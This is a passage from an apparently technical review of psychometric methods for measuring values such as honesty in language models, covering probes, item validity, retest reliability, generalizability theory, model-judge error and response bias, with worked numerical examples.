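Evaluators can also let the model write freely and score the result. Ye and colleagues describe several scoring methods, including dictionaries that count value-related words, trained classifiers, language models used as judges, and human coders. A dictionary is easy to use but crude. It would count a reply that begins "To be honest, this is a masterpiece" as evidence of honesty, even if the manuscript is terrible.

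A model judge or human coder needs a definition and a rule for each score. For the manuscript service, the rule could be to score whether the reply names the book's main fault, which is close to what the company wants to know. Broader rules assume that coders can distinguish the value from the style, but a blunt reply can easily look more honest than a gentle one with the same content. Evaluators also have to pay people to code a sample to find out whether a model judge makes this mistake.

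### Activation probes

Researchers could build an activation probe for honesty by training a classifier on the numbers the model computes at one layer for honest and flattering replies to the same manuscripts. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A higher total means the reply looks more like the honest examples.

This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders for their commercial models. It also needs training examples that differ only in honesty. If the honest replies are also longer or contain less praise, the classifier may learn length or praise instead, so researchers add control tasks. Ye and colleagues report evidence that values learned in training and values requested in a prompt depend on partly different internal components. A classifier trained on a model that was told to be honest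 could therefore miss the honesty the model shows without instructions.

| Probe | Items | Score | Main assumption | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating-scale questionnaire | General statements or portraits | Average rating | Ratings reflect priorities | Low | Model endorses whatever sounds good |
| Forced choice | Two or more competing values | Wins or Bradley-Terry scores | One ordering explains the choices | Low, but grows with the number of pairs | Order or label decides the choice |
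| Concrete dilemma | Situations with actions matched to values | Wins or Bradley-Terry scores | Model acts for the matched value | Moderate | Stakes decide the choice |
| Coded free text | Open questions or tasks | Codes from people, software or a model | Coder can separate value from style | High, because people must check the codes | Tone passes for content |
| Activation probe | Contrasting labelled texts | Classifier output | Texts differ only in the value | High, and needs internal access | Classifier learns another difference |

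### Which situations to sample

Whichever probe they choose, evaluators have to decide which situations it should cover. Only two of the honesty probe's twelve statements concern creative work. That is a reasonable share for a claim about honesty in everyday life, but too small for a claim about a service that reviews manuscripts. To cover the service properly, an evaluator could vary whether the writer asked for criticism, whether the fault is minor or fatal, and whether there is still time to fix it. Each of the eight resulting combinations needs several items.

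The mix of situations can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness in 90 per cent of cases where the truth hurts a little and in 20 per cent of cases where it hurts a lot. With 20 mild cases and 10 severe ones, it chooses honesty in 20 of the 30 cases. With 10 mild and 20 severe, it does so in only 13. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. When choices depend on a context that the analysis leaves out, and the pairs are drawn uniformly, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average win rate, regardless of how much is at stake in each case.

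Someone also has to judge whether each item is relevant to the value. Ye and colleagues say that researchers rarely check this for new items written by people or models. Annotators usually read a text and label the value they see in it, but they may rely on stereotypes. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested the labels in two existing datasets by asking people whether they would say or do what 20 items from each described, then comparing the answers with those people's own value scores. Only one item from the first dataset and two from the second correlated with the value on their label. With 40 people per item, this test would miss about half of the items with a true correlation of 0.3, but that alone can't explain such poor results.

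Language models are also unreliable at writing items. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a given value, but when people rated the 80 replies, only nine correlated with the intended value. To express power, GPT-4o advised a lonely person to cultivate influential circles and gain recognition, which the researchers found forced and exaggerated. An item like this measures tolerance for a caricature of the value. The researchers then asked for five different views on each question, with no target value. About 70 per cent of these replies correlated with some value, a modest improvement on the 59 per cent of targeted replies that did.

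### Value Portrait

Value Portrait uses this second method and determines what each reply measures from people's own values. Han and colleagues began with about 1.1 million messages from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, and the advice column Dear Abby. Automatic filters and a manual review reduced these to 104 messages, 26 from each source. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each, making 520 items.

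The researchers recruited 681 people, and an average of 46 rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also completed the PVQ-21, a shorter version of the PVQ-40. A reply became an item for a value if its ratings correlated significantly with the raters' scores on that value, with a correlation of at least 0.3. For example, one message was a question about how to stop impulse spending out of boredom. One reply was to try urban exploration and geocaching, and its ratings correlated 0.35 with hedonism scores.

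Forty-four language models then rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts. Han and colleagues used three wordings, each with the answer options in both orders, and centred the average ratings. Most models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition.

This design uses messages from real people and ties each item to measured human values instead of an annotator's impression. But the ties are weak, since a correlation of 0.3 means that a value accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variance in ratings of a reply. Some may also be due to chance. Of the 5,200 correlations (520 replies by ten values), 549 passed the cut-off in either direction. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value has about a 4 per cent chance of passing, so around 220 correlations would pass even if no reply were related to any value.

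Han and colleagues point out that when a reply is positively linked to two values, those values are usually neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as the theory predicts. But chance would produce a similar pattern, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours too. Testing the items on a second group of raters would be a better check.

The coverage is also narrower than the sources suggest. The filters favoured messages that could bring out many values. Half of the final set concerns philosophy and ethics, and 4.8 per cent technology. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a model expresses values when helping someone with code.

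Even a sound human correlation may not carry over to models. For example, one reply advises a lonely person to contact family and old friends. Among the raters, agreement with it correlated 0.49 with achievement and –0.34 with benevolence. A model might agree with this reply simply because it is ordinary advice, and the model's achievement score would rise. What an item measures depends on why respondents answer it differently, and models may do so for reasons unrelated to people's.

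Han and colleagues offer some evidence from models. Scores on items for the same value tended to rise and fall together across models. When they instructed GPT-4o to prioritise universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the score for that value rose most. But when they told it to prioritise benevolence, benevolence rose by 0.11 and security by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. However, benevolence was already among its highest scores, so it may have had little room to rise. Alternatively, the benevolence items may measure something else in GPT-4o.

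Value Portrait also asks models to judge replies rather than write them. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses the same items but calculates how likely a model is to produce each of the five replies. This method no longer relies on the model's description of itself, but the probability also depends on whether GPT-4o's phrasing resembles the model's own.

### Values in conflict

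Zhang and colleagues, who gave ten models the PVQ-40, also tested them on conflicts between values. They used twelve pairs of values from opposing parts of Schwartz's circle. Power and achievement each conflict with universalism and benevolence. Self-direction and stimulation each conflict with security, conformity and tradition, while hedonism conflicts only with conformity and tradition.

The researchers wrote three scenarios for each pair of values, set in public, professional and personal life. In one, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses. Each scenario has blanks, such as the sport and the injury, with several possible fillings, and GPT-4o turned them into five different stories. With variations in the instructions, this produced 1,440 questions. In the neutral version, the model generates an answer about what the people should do and why. GPT-4o then rates from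 1 to 6 how closely the answer's author resembles someone guided by each of the two values.

All ten models gave tradition and benevolence higher relative priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64 points. Conformity fell in nine models, by an average of 0.99. The instructions also had a large effect. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was higher when the model played a character who favoured the value than when it had no role, and lower when it played an opponent. When the researchers demanded an immediate, binding choice in an emergency, security rose in all ten models.

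This design prevents a model from scoring high by endorsing every value in general terms, and the changing details make memorised answers less useful. The judge, GPT-4o, also agreed with three student coders about as closely as they agreed with one another. On a sample of 150 answers, the average correlation in similarity ratings was 0.75 between GPT-4o and the students, and 0.76 among the students.

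The comparison between the questionnaire and the conflict scenarios is harder to interpret. The PVQ-40 questions are about whether the model resembles a described person, while the scenario questions are about what other people should do. A shift in results between them could come from this change in the question or from the details of a few scenarios. Benevolence, for example, appears in only six of the 36 scenarios, always against power or achievement, which models tend to rate low anyway.

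The conflicts also leave gaps in the ranking. None of them compares benevolence with tradition, and no chain of comparisons connects the two, so the Bradley-Terry model could not rank one above the other. Zhang and colleagues can compare them only by assuming that a score on GPT-4o's six-point scale means the same thing for both values.

Zhang and colleagues use Schwartz's theory, not human answers, to decide which values each scenario tests. Three students rated the models' replies, but the study did not ask people with known values to resolve the dilemmas themselves. It therefore can't show that people who care more about tradition are more likely to choose the side labelled "tradition", let alone that models choose it for the same reason.

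## Estimating reliability across runs, wordings and time

Each of these probes produces a score from one wording, one set of random draws and one date, and an evaluator needs to know how much the score would change if any of these did. Psychologists usually find out by giving people the same test again after a few weeks, to give them time to forget their first answers. A language model in a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so the evaluator can repeat the test immediately. Deciding what to change between the two tests is harder.

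### What counts as a retest

The evaluator can send the same prompt again and sample a new response, which shows how much sampling affects the score. Rewording the instructions, reversing the answer options or shuffling the items shows how much the score depends on presentation. To Lin, prompts that mean the same thing are parallel forms, the psychologists' term for versions of a test that should be interchangeable. The evaluator can also put a conversation about something else, such as chess, before the questions, since users will seldom ask a deployed model about honesty in an empty chat. Finally, the evaluator can test the same commercial service again some weeks later.

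Retesting after a month is less informative for a model than for a person, because a model's weights stay the same unless somebody alters them. An evaluator who has downloaded the weights learns nothing by waiting. A company that hosts a model, however, may have updated it, edited a hidden system prompt or changed the software that runs it between tests. A change in score may then reflect a change in the system rather than an imprecise probe. Testing several times on each date helps to separate the two, because score differences between dates that are much larger than those within a date suggest that the service changed.

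Retest studies disagree partly because they change different things. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' personality scores varied significantly more than people's over repeated tests, and that the models' answers were very sensitive to rewording. The study of GPT-3.5 Turbo described earlier found stable scores over about four months, until the researchers gave the model a character to play.

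Some researchers would not count a thorough rewording as a retest. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test models that grade texts. They add typing errors and line breaks to the grading prompt and swap in synonyms, but they argue that a full rewrite creates a new instrument, which needs its own test. That makes sense for a company that will use one fixed prompt. But the claim that a model favours honesty isn't limited to one prompt, so anyone who makes it has to count differences in results between fair wordings as error.

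### Repeatability at temperature 0

At temperature 0 a model will usually repeat its answers to an identical prompt. This doesn't show that the answers measure the intended property, since a program that rated each statement by counting its letters would also repeat its answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that, for models that grade text, resampling a fixed prompt measures sampling noise but not the effect of phrasing, which differs between deployments.

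Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the noise either. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how the hardware groups the calculations, which may change with the number of other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and every later token then follows from a different text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared repeated essay grades at temperatures of 0.7 and 0. The higher temperature accounted for between 38 and 100 per cent of the variance between runs, depending on the model, and one model became deterministic at 0.

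An evaluator who wants to know what answers a service gives its users should sample at the temperature the service uses. Temperature 0 is still useful for testing the effect of wording, because sampling is then unlikely to be the cause of any change in the answers.

### Four coefficients

**Percentage agreement** is the share of items that receive the same answer in both tests. It estimates how often a single answer would recur, but it should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. On questions with two options, two runs that each picked option A at random 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of questions.

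**Rank-order correlation** replaces the scores with ranks before correlating them. Across models, it shows whether the model that scored highest the first time also scores highest the second time. Researchers can also calculate it within one model to see whether that model's values keep their order.

**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between respondents, here the models. One version, the ICC for absolute agreement, measures whether models keep the same scores, not just the same order. Suppose three models score 3, 4 and 5 under one wording and 4, 5 and 6 under another. Their order is unchanged, so the rank-order correlation is 1. The variance between models is 1 and the variance between the averages of the two wordings is 0.5, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

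**Cronbach's alpha** needs only one test. It measures internal consistency, meaning how strongly the items vary together across respondents. For k items:

α = k/(k – 1) × (1 – sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If models that score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Alpha estimates how strongly the score would correlate with a score from other items of the same kind. It doesn't measure how rewording the items would change the score, and it can be high merely because some models agree with everything.

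Percentage agreement is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on differences between respondents. Suppose ten models rate the twelve statements of the honesty probe twice. After the evaluator reverses the scale where necessary, every rating is 5, except that one model gives a single 6 in the first run and a different model gives a single 6 in the second. The two runs agree on 118 of 120 ratings, or 98 per cent, yet the correlation between the models' scores in the two runs is –0.11. If those two ratings had also been 5, the correlation would be undefined, because the scores would have no variance.

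The correlation correctly shows that the probe in this example can't rank the models. But almost every answer stayed the same, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models answer erratically. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends publishing the variance due to phrasing beside any reliability ratio, so that readers can see whether a low ratio comes from large errors or from similar respondents.

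### Separating the sources of error

The classical model puts everything that disturbs a score into a single error term, E. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed later, divides this error by source. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, describe its two stages. In a generalizability study, researchers vary several conditions together and estimate how much variance each contributes. In a decision study, they use these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

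Suppose that an evaluator gives the honesty probe to many models, in several wordings and with repeated runs, and estimates these illustrative variances for a single rating:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | Some models favour honesty more than others across all conditions |
| Model by wording | 0.15 | A wording raises some models' ratings and lowers others' |
| Model by item | 0.40 | A model favours honesty more on some items than on others, in its own pattern |
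| Residual | 0.60 | What remains, treated here as noise between runs |

Only the first is true variance for a claim about the model. Averaging reduces the others, but each one shrinks only when the evaluator averages over its own source:

reliability = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15/wordings + 0.40/items + 0.60/(wordings × items × runs))

"Runs" here means runs per wording. With twelve items, one wording and one run, the error is 0.15 + 0.40/12 + 0.60/12 = 0.233, and the reliability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.233) = 0.56.

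| Design | Wording error | Item error | Residual error | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.150 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.233 | 0.56 |
| 12 items, 1 wording, 20 runs | 0.150 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.186 | 0.62 |
| 24 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.192 | 0.61 |
| 12 items, 5 wordings, 1 run each | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.80 |

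Twenty runs of one wording require 240 answers and raise reliability only to 0.62, because the wording error of 0.15 appears in every run. Even with unlimited runs, the reliability of a single wording could not exceed 0.30/0.483, which also rounds to 0.62. Five wordings with one run each require 60 answers and raise reliability to 0.80.

The same variances explain why two evaluators can honestly publish very different reliabilities for the same probe. Each figure below is for a score based on twelve items, one wording and one run.

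| What the evaluator does | What counts as stable | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the identical prompt | Model, wording and item effects | 0.91 |
| Calculates alpha from one test | Model and wording effects | 0.84 |
| Repeats the items in a new wording | Model and item effects | 0.63 |
| Generalises to new items and wordings | Model effects only | 0.56 |

Alpha is 0.84 because all twelve items in the test share one wording. A model that does better with that wording gets higher ratings on every item, so the ratings correlate for a reason unrelated to honesty. An evaluator who publishes only this alpha greatly overstates how well the probe supports a general claim about the model.

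These coefficients concern the order of models, but the company with the manuscript service compares one model's score with a fixed cut-off of 4.5. Wordings that raise or lower every model's score together therefore also add to the error. Suppose these shared shifts have a variance of 0.10. With one wording, the total error variance is then 0.333, and its square root, the standard error of measurement, is 0.58 points. The model that scored 4.8 is only about half a standard error above the cut-off, so the company could easily have rejected it using another wording. With five wordings, the standard error falls to 0.31, and the model is still only about one standard error above the cut-off.

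The formula treats the residual as noise that more runs will average out. But in a study with only one run per wording and item, the residual also includes any effect specific to one combination of model, item and wording, which more runs can't remove. At temperature 0, such effects may make up nearly the whole residual, in which case reliability would still be about 0.56 with twenty runs.

The best design depends on the variances, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in deployment. Adding wordings or items for a language model requires only more queries, whereas adding human raters or test sessions requires more people and time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, similarly argues against reporting a single ICC,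 because it can't show whether an audit needs more runs or more models. A pilot with only a few models will estimate the variance between models poorly, even if it collects many thousands of answers.

### Wordings and runs in 366,120 forced choices

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) compared repeated questions with varied ones. Each question named two competing considerations, such as two of Schwartz's ten values, along with a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model had to write a dilemma that fit and then choose a side. The 45 pairs of values, seven fields, three levels of severity and three deadlines made 2,835 conditions, each with five variants. Parallel sets of questions covered preferences between types of evidence and between sources of information. Eight models answered every question at temperature 0, giving 340,200 responses, and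 retests added 25,920 for a total of 366,120.

For values, the models made the same choice on retest in 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of cases, but all five variants of a condition produced the same choice in only 57.4 to 69.2 per cent. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how each dilemma frames the choice and only slightly from random noise.

The contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. If five answers split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs still agree, and if they split three to two, four pairs agree. Counted in pairs, the variants agreed between about 74 and 88 per cent of the time, and this is the fair figure to compare with the retest.

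The variants also differ in more than wording, because each model wrote a new story for every variant. A model that chooses security in one story and universalism in another may be responding sensibly to different facts. Lee acknowledges that the models didn't face identical dilemmas. A set of fixed stories, each reworded several times, would isolate the effect of wording.

Lee also reports that at least three of the five variants agreed in every condition, and says this confirms that models have genuine preferences. But with only two options, at least three of any five answers must match, so random answers would produce the same result.

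Lee says that the retest took place after three to four weeks and that the results cover 16 March to 10 April 2026. But the paper gives access dates of 9 and 10 April for two of the eight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which leaves too little time to retest them within that period. The consistency checks covered four of the seven fields. Outsiders can't settle these points because the organisation behind the benchmark, which Lee runs, doesn't release its scenario texts or scoring algorithms.

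Agreement was lowest for close comparisons such as security against universalism, and near its maximum for lopsided ones such as hedonism against universalism. A simple explanation is that all eight models ranked both security and universalism in their top three, so small details could tip the choice. Lee instead attributes the low agreement to the two values being neighbours in Schwartz's theory, but they aren't adjacent on his circle of values. The low agreement on this pair weakens Lee's most prominent finding, that four models put universalism first and four put security first.

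### Stability across conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) varied the conversation that came before the questionnaire. They tested 21 models from six families, including LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books in one experiment and 50 real people in another. A second copy of the model, acting as a human user, began a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The researchers then gave the model the PVQ-40, asking each item separately after the same conversation.

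For each value, they ranked the characters after a few messages about one topic, such as chess or grammar, and correlated that order with the order after another topic. The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an average correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. The order of participants in long-term studies of human values was more stable, even over years, with correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

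The same model looked much steadier when it had no character to play and the measure was the order of its own ten values. The order after one topic correlated 0.84 with the order after another, compared with human figures of 0.66 and 0.59 for this kind of stability. Kovač and colleagues warn against concluding that the model has human-level stability, since the people had lived through years of change. But the two results show why researchers have to report what they correlated. Simulating a population requires characters who stay different from one another, while describing the default assistant requires its priorities to stay in the same order.

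As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, the order of Mixtral's fictional characters became less stable, with the correlation falling from 0.42 to about 0.16. The order of values within each character remained equally stable. According to Kovač and colleagues, the characters were drifting towards a similar profile of values. The lower correlation does indicate a failure in this case, because a model that plays a wizard and a villain should not give them the same values.

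### Stability across formats

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, kept the questions the same and varied the answer format. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. The options ran from most to least agreement in some versions and from least to most in others, and the models replied with either a number or the full text of an option. The researchers used temperature 0 and averaged three runs of each question.

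Across the human populations of 15 countries, answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often shifted a model's average answer by more than that. A study using only one format could therefore report that a model's opinions resemble those of one country when another format would have suggested a different country. Averaging the three runs reduces sampling noise but does not remove the effect of the format.

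In a second experiment, the models compared 100 pairs of cover letters for each of six cultural dimensions. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters in each pair to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the rating scale from four to five or six points significantly affected the results on five dimensions. Results changed significantly on three dimensions when the models had to give reasons before their ratings, and on three when they took the role of a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager.

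Not all of these changes are trivial. A career coach and an employer could reasonably value different things in a letter, though Khan and colleagues argue that the three roles should lead to the same view of its quality. Reasoning first may also produce a more considered answer, so the difference between the two formats may not be just noise. Reversing the order of the options is a cleaner test because the question itself doesn't change. Khan and colleagues also found that offering a neutral option could eliminate an apparent preference, which is relevant to later disputes about whether models have coherent utilities.

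### Error from model judges

Coded free text adds another source of error, because someone has to score the replies. If a language model does it, the judge's reliability limits that of the probe. Sunkavalli had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, with at least three runs per essay. The models included several versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama. For the Portuguese essays, which have a scale of 0 to 1,000, the variance divided as follows:

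| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 60.2% |
| Judge (some are stricter throughout) | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Runs | 7.8% |

The judges' average grades differed by as much as 219 points for the same essays. Their correlations with human grades ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 and could not reveal this difference, because correlation ignores how high or low the grades are overall. If one judge scores every model in a study, its strictness affects them all alike and does not change the ranking. But a company that applies a cut-off, or compares scores from two studies with different judges, may mistake the judge's strictness for a property of the model.

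These variances can also help in choosing between more runs and more judges. For ranking essays, one run by one judge gives a reliability of about 0.72. Ten runs by the same judge raise it to 0.79, while one run from each of three judges raises it to 0.89. As with wordings, averaging over the larger source of error helps more. Song and colleagues similarly found that combining human and model scores improved reliability for essays by 30 learners of Chinese, although the human raters were more reliable overall.

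Adding judges doesn't remove an error that they all share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate the quality of teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the ratings of trained human observers. Hardy and Kim then measured how far the models' ratings departed from how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the variance in this error. A panel of judges can therefore look highly reliable while they all give higher ratings for the same irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

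Judges also change when their developers release new versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average grades shifted significantly in every pair. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which was 133 points stricter. A proportional shift on the honesty probe's six-point scale would be about 0.67 points, more than twice the margin by which the model that scored 4.8 passed the cut-off. If an evaluator scored one model's replies with the old judge and another's with the new one, the second model could look less honest just because its judge was stricter.

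The remedy is to have each new version of the judge score the same set of texts. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time, while the smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100. Calibrating each judge against 100 human-graded essays removed most of the difference in strictness, but disagreements about particular essays remained. Fixing the version in advance helps only while the provider still offers it, and one of the twelve judges became unavailable midway through the study.

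### The ceiling on correlations

Unreliable scores also weaken the evidence that evaluators need for later steps, such as whether the honesty probe predicts honest feedback. Random error scatters both sets of scores and pulls their correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation the evaluator can expect on average is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the honesty probe has a reliability of 0.56 and coded feedback on manuscripts has a reliability of 0.70, this maximum is √(0.56 × 0.70), or 0.63, even if the priority for honesty completely determines the feedback. Using five wordings would raise the probe's reliability to 0.80 and the maximum to 0.75.

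Human ratings have the same limitation when evaluators use them as the standard. On the four sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's study, two trained human raters correlated with each other at only 0.62 to 0.77. The best model judge for each set correlated with one of those raters at 0.51 to 0.69, and on one set it agreed with that rater more closely than the other human did. A correlation of 0.6 with a single human rater may therefore be nearly as high as the comparison allows.

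Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error. If the observed correlation between the honesty probe and the feedback is 0.30, the corrected estimate is 0.30/0.63, or 0.48. This correction for unreliability makes little difference to a correlation near zero. With the same ceiling, the average correlation of –0.067 between statements and scenarios in the study of 25 models would become only –0.11.

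The correction doesn't add evidence either. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about –0.16 to 0.66. Dividing both ends by 0.63 gives an interval from about –0.26 to 1.05, which includes zero and extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. Evaluators should therefore publish the observed correlation and its interval alongside the corrected one.

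The reliability used in the correction also has to match the claim. If the evaluator used the 0.91 from repeating an identical prompt, the corrected correlation would be about 0.38 instead of 0.48, because the calculation would treat the effects of one wording as part of the model's priority for honesty. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same model judge scores both the answers to the probe and the feedback on manuscripts, and it gives blunt replies higher scores, this bias can raise both scores together. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction raises it further.

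## Ruling out response bias, memorised items and test awareness

A model that agrees with every statement can get a highly reliable score that has nothing to do with honesty. The evaluator therefore has to check for other specific causes of the same score, such as a habit of picking high numbers, a preference for answers that sound good, a questionnaire that was in the training data, or a change in behaviour when the model detects a test.

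### Trait and bias in one equation

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe every answer with one equation:

x = m + k(θ – m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating and m is the midpoint of the scale. The trait, θ, is the respondent's position on the construct. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and –1 for a reverse-keyed item. The response bias, b, is the respondent's tendency to choose higher or lower numbers whatever the item says, and ε is noise.

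With k = +1, the equation reduces to θ + b + ε. With k = –1, it becomes 2m – θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m – θ + b

These are the means of the original ratings, before the evaluator reverses anything. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (forward mean – reverse mean)/2

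b = (forward mean + reverse mean)/2 – m

Suppose two models take a test with a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Reverse mean | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Trait | 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2 | 3 + 2.4/2 = 4.2 |
| Bias | 8.0/2 – 3 = 1.0 | 6.0/2 – 3 = 0 |

Model A agrees with almost everything and has hardly any of the trait, while model B has a lot of the trait and no bias. A test with only forward-keyed items would give both a score of 4.2.

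The honesty probe has six statements of each kind, so its ordinary score already equals the trait estimate. But the score doesn't show how much bias cancelled out. A model could score 4.8 with a forward mean of 5.0 and a reverse mean of 2.4, which gives a bias of 0.2, or with means of 5.9 and 3.3, which gives a bias of 1.1. The second result is less trustworthy because its forward ratings are so close to 6 that the top of the scale may have capped some of them, which would make the probe understate the model's preference for honesty. Evaluators should therefore report the bias next to the score.

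If the keying is unbalanced, part of the bias stays in the score. When a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score equals θ + (1 – 2p)b. A forward-only questionnaire includes the whole bias, and one with a quarter of its items reversed includes half of it. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower a biased model's score by changing the share of reversed items. Meyer and colleagues calculated separate profiles from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the two differed substantially even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

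The same method works for choices between options. Suppose a model chooses the honest action in 90 per cent of dilemmas that list it first and in 40 per cent of dilemmas that list it second. The model's preference for honesty is then about 65 per cent, and its position in the list adds or subtracts 25 points. A test that always listed the honest action first would give a figure of 90 per cent.

### Bias in 56 models

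Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary ones. It covers the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered the same questionnaire.

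With many respondents, the correlation between forward and reverse means shows whether traits or biases vary more. Differences in a trait push the two means in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. If this correlation is r and the noise is small, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance between respondents.

For neuroticism, r was –0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the variance among people and 84 per cent among models. Across the five traits, the shares were 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, so their answers reflected only bias. Without them, the correlations among models still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74, which implies bias shares of roughly 78 to 87 per cent.

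The researchers then added 24 instruments that measure attitudes to risk, bringing the total to 29, and compared the models with 1,507 people. Some of the added instruments were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 in the models, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. Psychologists would normally take values like these as good evidence that the items measure one trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha turned negative, reaching –0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of answers was –0.95 for the models and –0.41 for people.

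A version of the honesty probe shows how this happens. Suppose that across models the trait has a variance of 0.10 and bias has a variance of 0.40, and that noise adds a variance of 0.50 to each rating. If all twelve statements were forward-keyed, alpha would be 0.92, even though bias accounts for four-fifths of the stable variance. If six were reverse-keyed, alpha would drop to 0.45.

That second figure is too low. Bias still increases the variance of each item but cancels out of the total, and the reliability of the balanced score is 0.71. The evaluator can recover this figure by reverse-scoring one of the two statements about each situation, averaging each pair, and calculating alpha from the six averages. A low or negative alpha on a balanced instrument is therefore a clear sign of bias, but it can understate how much else the instrument measures. The correlation between forward and reverse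 means is more direct evidence of bias.

Meyer and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The relation between keying and consistency remained strong in all ten of their prompting conditions, whether the models saw the items separately or together and whether the scale ran up or down. The word "not" wasn't the problem either, since the Big Five correlations barely changed when the researchers dropped the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation. A simple habit of agreeing doesn't explain the results, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

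### What the bias result means for values

These shares describe differences between models, so a bias share of 84 per cent doesn't mean that 84 per cent of GPT-5.4's neuroticism score is bias. Like reliability, the share depends on which respondents take the test. It would be higher in a group of models whose biases varied just as much but whose traits were more similar.

The results also depend on which models were tested. Half of the open models had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies usually choose for demanding work have. On an index of bias across several instruments, the open models averaged 0.48 and the proprietary ones 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and none of the correlations between size and bias was statistically significant. Ten proprietary models are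 too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that bias is weaker, though still present, in the systems a company would be most likely to buy.

The study also covered personality and risk but not values, and it used only temperature 0. Its equation has no term for a preference for the middle or the extremes of the scale.

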